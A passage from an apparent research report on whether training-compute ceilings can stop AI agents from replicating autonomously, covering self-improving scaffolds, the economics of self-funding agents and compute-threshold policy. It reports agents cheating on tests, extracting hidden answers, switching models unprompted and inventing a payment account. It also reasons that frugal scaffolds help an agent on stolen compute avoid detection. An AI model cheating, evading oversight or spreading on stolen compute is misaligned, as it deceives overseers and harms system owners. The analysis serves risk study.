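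In ReCreate, the optimiser and the working agent have separate scaffolds, so a better working agent doesn't make the optimiser better. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) removes this separation by rewriting its own scaffold around a frozen model. In such systems, an agent proposes a change to its own code, the new version is tested, and successful versions become starting points for further changes. If the agent's job is programming, a better version may also be better at programming its successors, so the gains could compound rather than just add up.

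### General agents as designers

ReCreate used a special procedure for improving agents, which its designers tested themselves. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what ordinary programming agents can do without such a procedure. Each agent received a sandbox, practice tasks and a limited allowance of calls to a language model, and had to build another agent. The models used as builders included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several open-weight models.

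The five kinds of work were competition maths, science questions, competitive programming, software repair, and long command-line tasks. The designer had 12 hours for each of the first three and 24 for the other two. It could submit its agent for testing as often as its budget allowed, and learned which practice tasks the agent had solved. The final score came from unseen tasks.

The language model inside the new agent ran on a single A100 chip for maths, science and competitive programming. A strong model designed a scaffold for a smaller one that it couldn't retrain, which is fairly close to the situation under a training-compute ceiling.

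The designers rarely matched human-built scaffolds, and most of those that did were closed models. Results also varied widely between runs of the same designer. ReCreate's results were much better, for several possible reasons. Its optimiser could read full records of each attempt, while Lu's evaluation service returned only limited feedback. ReCreate also had a predefined method for turning failures into changes, which is a large part of the job that Lu and colleagues left to the agent. The two studies also used different human-built scaffolds for comparison. Lu and colleagues chose OpenHands and another established scaffold for software repair and command-line work, so their agents may have been compared with stronger scaffolds.

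| Study | What the agent changes | What it learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCreate | another agent's scaffold | full records of attempts | beat human-designed agents in 13 settings |
| The Meta-Agent Challenge | writes a new agent | scores on practice tasks | rarely matched human-built scaffolds |
| SEA-Eval | its own memory | its own earlier runs | token use fell 68% in one framework and barely in the other |

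High variance is less of a weakness in a search than in a product. A designer that matched the best human scaffold in only one run out of ten would have an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent runs, and anyone could then copy the result. Under a ceiling that lasts for years, people could do many such runs. But they would need a reliable way to recognise a successful one, and the agents sometimes interfered with the test.

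Lu and colleagues tested how the agents behaved under pressure by giving some of them no working access to the language model that their new agent needed. The agents clearly broke the rules in seven of eight trials and found a legitimate solution in the eighth. GPT-5.3-Codex also extracted hidden answers during an ordinary run. An automatic search that rewards high scores will keep a scaffold that cheats unless somebody catches the cheating, and that scaffold may be useless outside the test.

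### Agents that train other models

Agents can also run post-training. The PostTrainBench benchmark tests them on this work, and Lu and colleagues describe it as the counterpart of their own challenge. Anthropic has tried something similar. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*, the company asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix ten behavior problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more powerful model.

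Sonnet tried more than 50 ideas in about 60 hours. The method it settled on used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early Opus much closer to the finished one. In the wider experiment, some of Claude's methods for reducing problems such as deception also worked on models much larger than the ones it had used to develop them.

A weaker model can therefore help train a stronger one, at least when people define the problem, supply the models and computing power, and judge the result, as they did here. The aim was better behavior, such as less flattery of users, which doesn't require discovering a new skill. It would be a bigger step for an agent to teach a capped model to earn money or keep a server running. Anthropic also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 research runs (2.4%), a lower rate than in Lu's pressure test.

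An agent with access to several models could also switch the model it runs on. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the security company Irregular saw agents do this without being told to.

### Does each round make the next one easier?

Improvements accumulate if later copies keep them, and they compound if each one also speeds up the search for the next. The difference has a large effect on how far a ceiling can be stretched. Suppose the first round of improvement is worth one doubling of training compute, and every later round is worth r times as many doublings as the one before. The total is then

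1 + r + r² + ... = 1 / (1 − r) doublings,

provided that r is less than 1. The table applies this to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| r | Total doublings | Total gain | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4× | 4 × 10^24 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32× | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,024× | 1.0 × 10^27 |

If r is 0.5, the model never reaches the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP. If r is 0.9, the model ends up far beyond 10^26, though only after dozens of rounds. If r is 1 or more, the formula has no limit, although in practice something else would run out, such as useful changes to make. None of these studies measured r, and even in a careful experiment it might be hard to tell 0.8 from 0.9 after only a few rounds.

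The inherited-notes result doesn't settle whether improvements accumulate, because Digital Trends gives only the first and last success rates. If each handover removed the same share of the remaining failures, the rates would have been roughly 45%, 60%, 70%, 78% and 84%. The percentage-point gains would shrink even though the notes stayed just as effective. Alternatively, most of the gain may have come from the first set of notes, and little from the later ones. A harder task would distinguish these possibilities better, because it would leave more room for improvement before the success rate reached 100%.

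The examples from ReCreate suggest that gains from improving scaffolds will level off. Telling an agent to check its answer before submitting draws on an ability the model already has, and that instruction can be added only once. After the optimiser has dealt with the common oversights, the remaining failures will more often be problems the model can't solve. GenericAgent's token savings must also level off, because even a perfect procedure takes some tokens to carry out. Gundlach and colleagues also thought there might be limited room to improve on today's scaffolds.

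The best case for compounding is in programming, where the improved agent can work on its own software. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code seems to fit this, but the company released several stronger models over the same period, so we can't attribute the increase to better software around any one of them. Anthropic also says its engineers still direct and review the work. A test of compounding under a ceiling would have to freeze the weights, let the agent improve its own scaffold for many rounds, and measure whether later versions find improvements faster than earlier ones.

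### Mistakes that pass from copy to copy

Notes can preserve errors as well as lessons. Suppose each copy rewrites the notes and has a 2% chance of spoiling an essential instruction. The chance that the instruction survives is 0.98^20, or about 67%, after 20 generations and about 13% after 100. A copy could avoid this by passing on the original file unchanged and adding to it, but then the file keeps growing and the model has to find the relevant part.

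Replication filters out some mistakes, because a copy whose notes prevent it from reproducing leaves no descendants to inherit them. It doesn't filter out errors that cause trouble only later. For example, a copy might record a quick way to set up servers that also makes them easy for investigators to find. Every descendant would inherit the method, and investigators might discover them all in the same week. Shared notes can therefore make copies fail together, so having many copies protects them less.

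Experience can also be correct but unhelpful. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between failing to extract a useful lesson from a task and failing to find the right lesson when it's needed. They attribute OpenClaw's rising costs to its reliance on memorised shortcuts, which broke easily when other tasks came in between. In Rodionov's maze experiments, practice on seven easier mazes lowered GPT-5.5's scores. ReCreate makes edits only at the end of a batch, so a fix that suits one task is less likely to become a general rule.

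### Can a weak model manage without a stronger one?

The inherited-notes test is the best evidence that it can, at least for some tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained with less than 10^24 FLOP by the earlier estimate, improved by reading notes from other copies of itself. However, it already succeeded 45% of the time without notes, so the early copies had plenty of successes to write about. A model that always fails can record only what didn't work. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with tasks that are too hard.

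Designing a scaffold seems to demand more. The open-weight models in Lu's test did worse than the closed ones, even though they worked inside Claude Code, a scaffold people had already built for programming. ReCreate also expects agents to automate this work only once models pass a threshold of reasoning and creativity. A model below that threshold might make its scaffold worse and be unable to tell.

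The threshold matters less if a stronger model can do the work first. A closed model could design a scaffold for Qwen3.5-9B today, and anyone could use it for years without access to the closed model. Lu's results suggest that people would still have designed a better one in mid-2026, but the test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September and writes its own tools for unfamiliar puzzle games.

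A replicator that has to maintain itself can't count on this help. If a website changes and the inherited scaffold stops working, an agent running on a small model has to repair it with that same model. It could download a fix if a programmer has published one, or pay a company for access to a stronger model until the company closes its account. Otherwise, how well it adapts depends on the notes it can write for itself, and the Anthropic result covers only five generations of such notes.

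## Can better engineering make an agent pay for itself?

An agent that inherits excellent notes will still stop running if it can't pay for its server. The models in AISI's replication tests could already rent a machine with cryptocurrency, but it is much less clear that an agent can earn enough to keep renting one. A better scaffold can make earning that money easier or harder.

### The break-even ratio

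The break-even ratio is what one copy of an agent earns divided by what it costs to run over the same time. A copy that earns $20 a day and costs $12 has a ratio of 1.67 and can save $8 a day. A copy with a ratio below 1 uses up its savings and then stops.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, count five kinds of cost: running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures. They compare the total with expected revenue over a chosen period. The period matters because one good week doesn't show that an agent can cover its costs for a year.

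A ratio above 1 keeps a single copy going, but a population also has to replace the copies that someone shuts down. Suppose a new copy needs $240 to start, for its first server and a reserve. A copy that saves $8 a day can then pay for another every 30 days. If 2% of copies disappear each day, the population grows by about 1.3% a day and doubles in 52 days. If 5% disappear, it shrinks. The condition for growth is

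(daily earnings − daily costs) / start-up cost > share of copies lost per day.

At a daily cost of $12, this requires a ratio above 1.4 at the lower loss rate and above 2 at the higher one. Qu and colleagues state the same condition without reference to money, saying that new copies must appear faster than defenders remove old ones. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a population threshold, so copies that earn more by working together might also need to reach a certain number before any of them can break even.

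Suppose programmers give the $20-a-day agent a scaffold that checks everything and tries each job several times. Its earnings rise to $30 a day, but its computing cost triples to $36. The agent does better work but now loses $6 a day. The table compares this change with two others.

| Agent | Earnings per day | Cost per day | Ratio | Saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $20 | $12 | 1.67 | $8 |
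| Better work, three times the computing cost | $30 | $36 | 0.83 | −$6 |
| Same work, 68% lower cost | $20 | $3.84 | 5.2 | $16.16 |
| Much better work, much higher cost | $60 | $40 | 1.5 | $20 |

One agent framework cut its token use by 68% by turning its experience into a short procedure. The table assumes that tokens are the agent's only cost. A saving like this would be worth more to the agent than the scaffold that raised its earnings by half.

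The ratio doesn't measure how fast an agent can replicate. The agent in the last row has a lower ratio than the original, but each copy saves enough to start another in 12 days instead of 30. It also has a smaller margin for error. If earnings fell by 35%, it would start to lose money, while the original would still break even.

### Anthropic's shop

In one of the best-documented attempts to have an agent run a business, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in a San Francisco office lunchroom in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent,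 acted as its wholesaler.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others requested metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes and then sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

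Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic thought better tools and prompts could fix many of these mistakes.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on the second phase that December. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the business had added machines in New York and London. The main changes to the scaffold were as follows.

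| Problem | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting prices and delivery times without research | A required check of both before any quote | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Selling below cost | Purchase prices always visible in the stock records | Better margins, along with the other changes |
| Customers who might not pay for special orders | A tool for creating payment links | Claudius could collect the money before ordering |
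| Too many discounts | A second agent as chief executive, to approve financial decisions | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits |

Anthropic counted the required check among the most effective changes. It was much less impressed with the chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Each refund or store credit lost the shop the full price of an item, so it could cost more than the discount it replaced. Anthropic concluded that the shop might have begun to make money despite its chief executive.

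Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. In one message it made a subtraction error that a line of code would have avoided. It reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the tools, because Anthropic also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and kept adjusting the setup throughout. Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made some of the tungsten cubes profitable. A cleaner comparison would give the new tools to Sonnet 3.7 and the old ones to Sonnet 4.5, with the same customers. The Sonnet 3.7 result would matter most under a training-compute ceiling, because operators could add the tools to a capped model but couldn't switch to a model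 that exceeded the ceiling.

The shop's profit also isn't enough to calculate a break-even ratio, because Anthropic did not report the cost of running the models, which sometimes talked to each other all night. People delivered the goods, approved purchases and helped the agents out of awkward deals. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose agents could ask staff for such help for a fee. An agent on its own would have to pay the full price of that labour.

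### Simulated businesses

Simulations let researchers give every model the same customers. Andon Labs created Vending-Bench before Project Vend, and the current version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year. Epoch AI notes that the headline score averages five runs and that this version added difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and has tools for notes and reminders. It writes 60 to 100 million tokens per run.

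According to the summary, the agent's instructions include a price of $100 per million output tokens, at which a run would cost between $6,000 and $10,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competitive version with three agents running rival machines. The price of tokens could therefore determine whether even the winner would cover its costs. One rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which is another reason to distrust profits from a simulation with easier competition.

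*CoffeeBench* (2026) reports both business results and running costs. An agent manages a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days in a market of other agents. The figures below are averages of three runs, and net income is before subtracting the cost of the model.

| Model | Revenue | Net income | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $35,560 | $15,925 | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $45,778 | $14,369 | $116 |

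GPT-6 Astra had higher sales than the other agent but lower net income, and it cost nearly three times as much to run. The difference in net income is small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in cost is clear. The income is simulated and depends on how large a business the designers invented, so dividing it by the running cost does not show that either agent could support itself a hundred times over.

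Financial trading has real prices and needs no deliveries, but model costs put an agent that starts with little money at a serious disadvantage, even if it trades as well as one with more. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, recommends judging trading agents after both trading and model costs, and estimates the yearly model cost as trading days × decisions per day × cost per decision. With 250 trading days, 100 decisions a day and 5 cents per decision, the model would cost $1,250 a year. An agent trading $1 million would need a return of only 0.125% to cover that, but one trading $10,000 would need 12.5%.

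### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animations, audio and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began in October 2025.

By July 2026, the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave it as 16.1% early that month. The Center used Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision until the critic approved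 it or the money ran out.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average project value at $632.60, which allows a rough break-even calculation. The table assumes that clients pay the full human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, that the agent completes projects of average value, and that it spends its whole budget every time.

| Model and scaffold | Projects completed acceptably | Budget per project | Expected pay per attempt | Ratio |
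|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | 1.05 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | 0.67 |

Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but its budget was three times as large, so its ratio is lower. This resembles the case of the invented agent whose better scaffold made it unprofitable. The real ratios may be higher, because the Center set the budgets high enough that agents would rarely reach them. On these assumptions, Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $100 per project.

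But half of the projects were worth $200 or less. If the agents' successes were worth $200 on average, all three ratios would be between 0.2 and 0.35. Clients would probably also refuse to pay a professional's price once cheap agents could do the same job.

An agent could do much better by attempting only the projects it was likely to complete, but judging its own chances is difficult. The Center built an automated judge that approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers approved 6.25%. At most, then, about 35% of the projects the judge approved would have satisfied the humans. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of one rendered from its own crude 3D model. The judge could miss this because detecting it requires opening the 3D file in the right program.

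As in Project Vend, the model and its setup changed at the same time. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Cowork scaffold, completed 4.17% of the projects. The earliest agents could spend at most $30 per project, and the Center later introduced the larger budgets and its critic together. The Center says the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much.

The test also leaves out much of a freelancer's work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the test's tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The agent gets a clear brief and all the files it needs, and it doesn't have to win a client's trust, settle a price or collect payment. The index also excludes projects that require direct contact with clients.

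### Agents that live on their own earnings

In February 2026, developer Sigil Wen announced the first AI that paid for its own existence, improved itself and replicated without human help, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. His open-source project, Automaton, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and a way to buy computing time. The agent can fund copies of itself if it earns enough, and it stops running if it runs out of money.

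The project's code doesn't show that any agent has paid for itself. *Position*, a critical analysis by COAI Research, says that the project provides no outside evaluation, benchmarks or adversarial tests. Sigil wrote in the project's description that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, which runs the agents. If Conway Cloud charges less than its servers cost, its owner is subsidising the agents, and the subsidy won't appear in their wallets.

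Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that such "sovereign" agents still depend on models controlled by large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies could close an agent's account. An agent using an open-weight model would avoid that dependence, but it would still have to run on someone's computer.

Checking a claim of self-funding requires separating earnings from gifts:

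earnings = closing balance − opening balance − money added by people + spending.

The Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* describes a project whose developer gave four coding agents the equivalent of €100 in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and later reduced the group to two. On 2 May 2026 the wallet held 113.89 of these digital dollars. At an exchange rate of $1.14 to the euro, that is about the original €100 rather than a gain, so the balance alone can't show whether the agents had earned anything.

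The platform build or die has better records because it ran many agents under the same rules. The platform's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* reports that each agent received a computer, a web address, a browser, an email account, a wallet and a starting balance from a person. Every call to a model cost the agent money. Its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) reports that the eight highest-spending public agents had spent $51.73 over 3,268 cycles of work, or about 1.6 cents per cycle. Stronger models cost far more. In the announcement *build or die*, the platform's maker, Raven, mentions an agent that spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week.

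*The Graveyard*, by build or die, lists 66 agents that had stopped by May 2026. People switched some off, and others used up their deposits. One offered a service for 950 cycles without getting a customer. Another answered five requests, all free. A third spent $2.61 on a website meant to pay people for watching advertisements. The list leaves out agents that were still running, so it doesn't show a failure rate, but the agents on it often built something and then couldn't sell it.

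They may also have been looking for customers in a very small market. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* tracks services that software can use and that charge per call. It found 96,056 with measured use and valued a month of their calls at $74,931 on 2 December 2026. That is about 78 cents per service. The valuation multiplies calls by list prices, so actual receipts may be lower. Even if every call was paid for in full, the total would cover only about 208 copies of an agent that costs $12 a day.

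Agents can also sell to people. Qu and colleagues mention one that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. An agent with these earnings and costs would earn about 1.19 times its running cost, before other expenses. But the two figures come from different systems, and a week is too short to show whether readers or advertisers would keep paying for mass-produced posts.

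The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that once agents can pay for themselves, they will pass better tools and strategies to their descendants and improve without an expensive training run. This is plausible if agents already earn more than they cost to run. If they earn less, a family of agents lasts only as long as people keep adding money, and the money may run out before any of them finds a strategy that works. A patient donor could fund many attempts, though, and once one succeeded, every later agent could copy it.

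### Computing time that the agent doesn't buy

An agent that steals computing time, or obtains it by fraud, avoids most of the costs in the ratio. It may not need to earn anything, in which case how far it spreads depends largely on how soon somebody discovers it.

Discovery can be more damaging to an agent than a shortage of money, because an owner who notices an intruder may remove every copy on the network at once and warn others, whereas a copy that runs short of money can save by working less. An agent that uses more stolen computation can work faster, but it's also easier to notice. Scaffolds that use little computation are therefore useful whether the agent steals computing time or pays for it, since they help it avoid detection in the first case and save money in the second.

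### Bookkeeping and judgement

Engineering has helped most with the parts of business that leave a definite record. A program can show what an item cost, block sales below that cost, confirm that a payment arrived and restart a server. It can also lower the cost of the same work, and none of this requires a model trained with more compute.

A program that decides whom to believe is harder to write. In the second phase of Project Vend, staff offered no evidence but convinced Claudius that a large group had voted for a particular name for its chief executive. Claudius then mistook this for a vote on who should have the job and announced that an employee had won. Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract on the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

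Designers can add a rule after each such mistake, and Anthropic reduced unwise discounts with better prompts. But when the chief executive cut discounts, refunds replaced them. People noticed that loss by checking the accounts. A self-funding agent would have to notice it alone, using the same model that had approved the refunds.

Deciding how much to spend on a job also takes judgement. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests this with 304 tasks, each with a budget and a price for every action. In some, the agent should pay for a better tool, and in others it should save the money. The benchmark takes the lower of an agent's scores on the two groups, because an agent that always buys the expensive tool would score well on one group without weighing the cost.

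Further training might improve these decisions. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, and it suggested reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions. Anyone with an open-weight model could try this, but nobody did in Project Vend, so we don't know whether it would make an agent firmer with customers without making it unpleasant to deal with.

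The one real advantage of a small capped model is that it can be very cheap to run. An agent that costs $1 a day can cover a day's costs with one small sale. Many of the agents on build or die had similarly low costs, spending a cent or two at a time, but some still ran out of money because hardly anyone wanted what they had made.

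## Can a training-compute ceiling hold while capability grows after training?

Scaffolds, run-time compute, fine-tuning and shared notes can all improve a model after pretraining, and a training-compute ceiling restricts hardly any of them. Critics conclude that compute limits can't last. Their argument, as it applies to a ceiling meant to prevent ARA, is as follows.

1. An agent can carry out ARA once it reaches a certain level of ability, whichever way it got there.
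2. A ceiling limits only the ability that a model gets from training.
3. People can add to that ability later while using little or no training compute.
4. What they add will keep growing until it makes up for the missing training.
5. Therefore a ceiling that prevents ARA today will eventually stop preventing it.

There is good evidence that people can make a model more capable after training with little additional compute. Davidson and colleagues found individual techniques that improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was equivalent to about 10 times more. Most of the disagreement is about whether these gains will keep growing, for which there is much less evidence.

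### Filters and ceilings

Governments have already used training-compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, but not to forbid training. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties, such as testing and incident reports, above 10^25.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called these thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that neither policy justifies its number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A count of training operations also excludes whatever people do after training, and it covers only a single model, when the danger may come from several models and tools working together.

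Much of her evidence is the progress of small models. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. People kept submitting newly trained models, so the rise is evidence that developers learned to train small models well, but it doesn't show how far anyone could have improved an old one.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker misjudged what the thresholds are for. They agree that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and want regulators to use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits that job because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. At any given time, a developer who uses less training compute also gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler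 accept that methods improve, but expect the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually.

They also recommend counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and measuring it every time would be impractical because so many developers fine-tune the same model. Regulators should instead allow for later capability gains when they choose the threshold, and evaluators should account for those gains when they test the model.

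Toby Ord's 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argued that thresholds are a way to regulate dangerous objects, whereas gains from run-time compute make the danger depend on how someone uses the object. Later papers mostly treat thresholds as an initial filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a simple but imprecise way to preselect models, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a growing view that they are useful for screening but can't be the whole system. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

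This does not justify a ceiling, because a ceiling's mistakes have different consequences from a filter's. If a filter misses a dangerous model, other laws still apply to it, and if it catches a harmless one, the developer does some unnecessary work. A ceiling used alone would leave the dangerous model unchecked and forbid the harmless one. Heim and Koessler think that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a model needs, and a ceiling would go further by using compute to decide whether the model may exist. But they accept precautionary measures that regulators can withdraw later, and a ceiling is easier to justify as a measure of that kind, used to gain time.

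### Ability that someone has to pay for

Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing run-time compute by one order of magnitude improves performance as much as increasing pretraining compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual run-time compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 he mentions. He warns that many techniques stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase, but adds that developers are raising this limit quickly.

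How an agent got its ability matters for ARA. Ord notes that each tenfold increase in run-time compute can make a system up to ten times as expensive to run. At that rate, an agent that spent $12 a day on compute would need $1,200 a day after a hundredfold increase, and the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. Such an agent might manage a difficult break-in but could hardly support itself. The first premise is therefore doubtful for gains from run-time compute, but more plausible for gains from fine-tuning and from scaffolds that don't use more tokens, because these make an agent more capable without making it more expensive to run.

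### How long would a ceiling last?

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let M be the distance between the ceiling and ARA, measured in effective compute. This is the factor by which a developer would have to exceed the ceiling to train a plain model capable of ARA, where "plain" means using only the methods in ordinary use when the ceiling took effect. Let G be the gain that people can get at once through better elicitation, and g the factor by which that gain grows each year. After t years the gain is G × g^t. It overtakes the ceiling when it equals M, so

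t = ln(M/G) / ln(g).

Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and a plain model would need 10^26, so M is 100. If G is 10, the remaining distance is a factor of 10. The gains cover it in 2.1 years if they triple every year, and in 5.7 years if they grow by half every year. The table gives the years for other distances, with G still at 10.

| Distance M | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
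| 100 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

If M is 10 or less, the ceiling has already failed when it takes effect. In this model, making the ceiling ten times stricter delays its failure by 5.7 years at g = 1.5 but only one year at g = 10, however strict it already is. A low ceiling is therefore a good defence only if growth is slow.

If the total gain levels off below M, it never overtakes the ceiling. Whether it levels off in time can depend on small differences in how quickly growth slows. Suppose the total gain starts at 10, triples in the first year, and each later year brings half as many doublings as the year before. It then grows by at most a factor of 9, so it never exceeds 90, and a ceiling with an M of 100 holds permanently. If each year instead brings 70% as many doublings as the last, the total gain could reach about 390, and it passes 100 after 2.8 years.

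M is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. No model has demonstrated ARA, so nobody knows how much training it takes. METR's example protocol for testing dangerous abilities adds a safety margin for later improvements, particularly in case someone steals the weights. A ceiling needs a margin for the same reason, but that margin has to cover all the years the ceiling is supposed to last.

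### How fast do gains after training grow?

The most direct attempt to estimate g is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), which Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote for the risk-assessment group SaferAI. They listed techniques from the 2023 survey and some others in order of publication and added up their compute-equivalent gains.

When a new technique partly overlapped with an older one, they raised the newer one's gain to a power below 1 before multiplying the two gains. For example, they credited solved examples in the prompt with a gain of 26 and chain of thought with a gain of 3. They guessed a power of 0.5 for chain of thought, which gave a combined gain of 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45. They combined five kinds of technique in a similar way, using one more guessed number for the overlap between kinds. Their central guess gave a tenfold increase per year.

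| Guess for how well different kinds combine | Yearly growth g | Years to overtake the ceiling (M = 100, G = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.45 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 (central) | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.6 |

The central figure is hard to believe. The formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000 when applied to their running totals for October 2023. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match a plain model trained with more than 2,000 times the compute they assume for GPT-4. They cite one impressive case, in which GPT-3.5 in the search scaffold LATS scored 86.9% on short programming problems, while plain GPT-4 averaged 79%. But by their figures GPT-4 took only about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so a gain slightly above 10 would explain that result.

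Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They noted that newer techniques often use more run-time compute, so some of the growth comes from higher spending. They had probably also missed some techniques, and expected these errors to roughly cancel out. They saw experiments on fixed models as the obvious next step.

Epoch AI lists only one other figure for yearly growth after training, a factor of 3 from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

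There is no long series of data for scaffolds. Producing one would require testing the same set of weights every year in the best scaffold then available, but developers change the model and the scaffold together, and drop a test once models do well on it. The short comparisons give different results. METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex significantly beat METR's own simple scaffolds, which suggests a g barely above 1 for agents that already have a sensible loop. On puzzle games, however, changes to the scaffold raised one model's score from 13% to 98% within months. I would treat 1.5 and 3 as reasonable illustrations, with no strong reason to prefer either.

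### Better pretraining under the same ceiling

A developer can also use better data and methods to train a more capable new model that stays under the ceiling. Researchers have measured these gains more often than gains made after training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

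capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, because models in one generation share data and methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

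e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a developer in July 2026 could match Llama 3.1 405B with only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train that model, which it released two years earlier. But the uncertainty is very large. The Llama 2 models alone give a yearly factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

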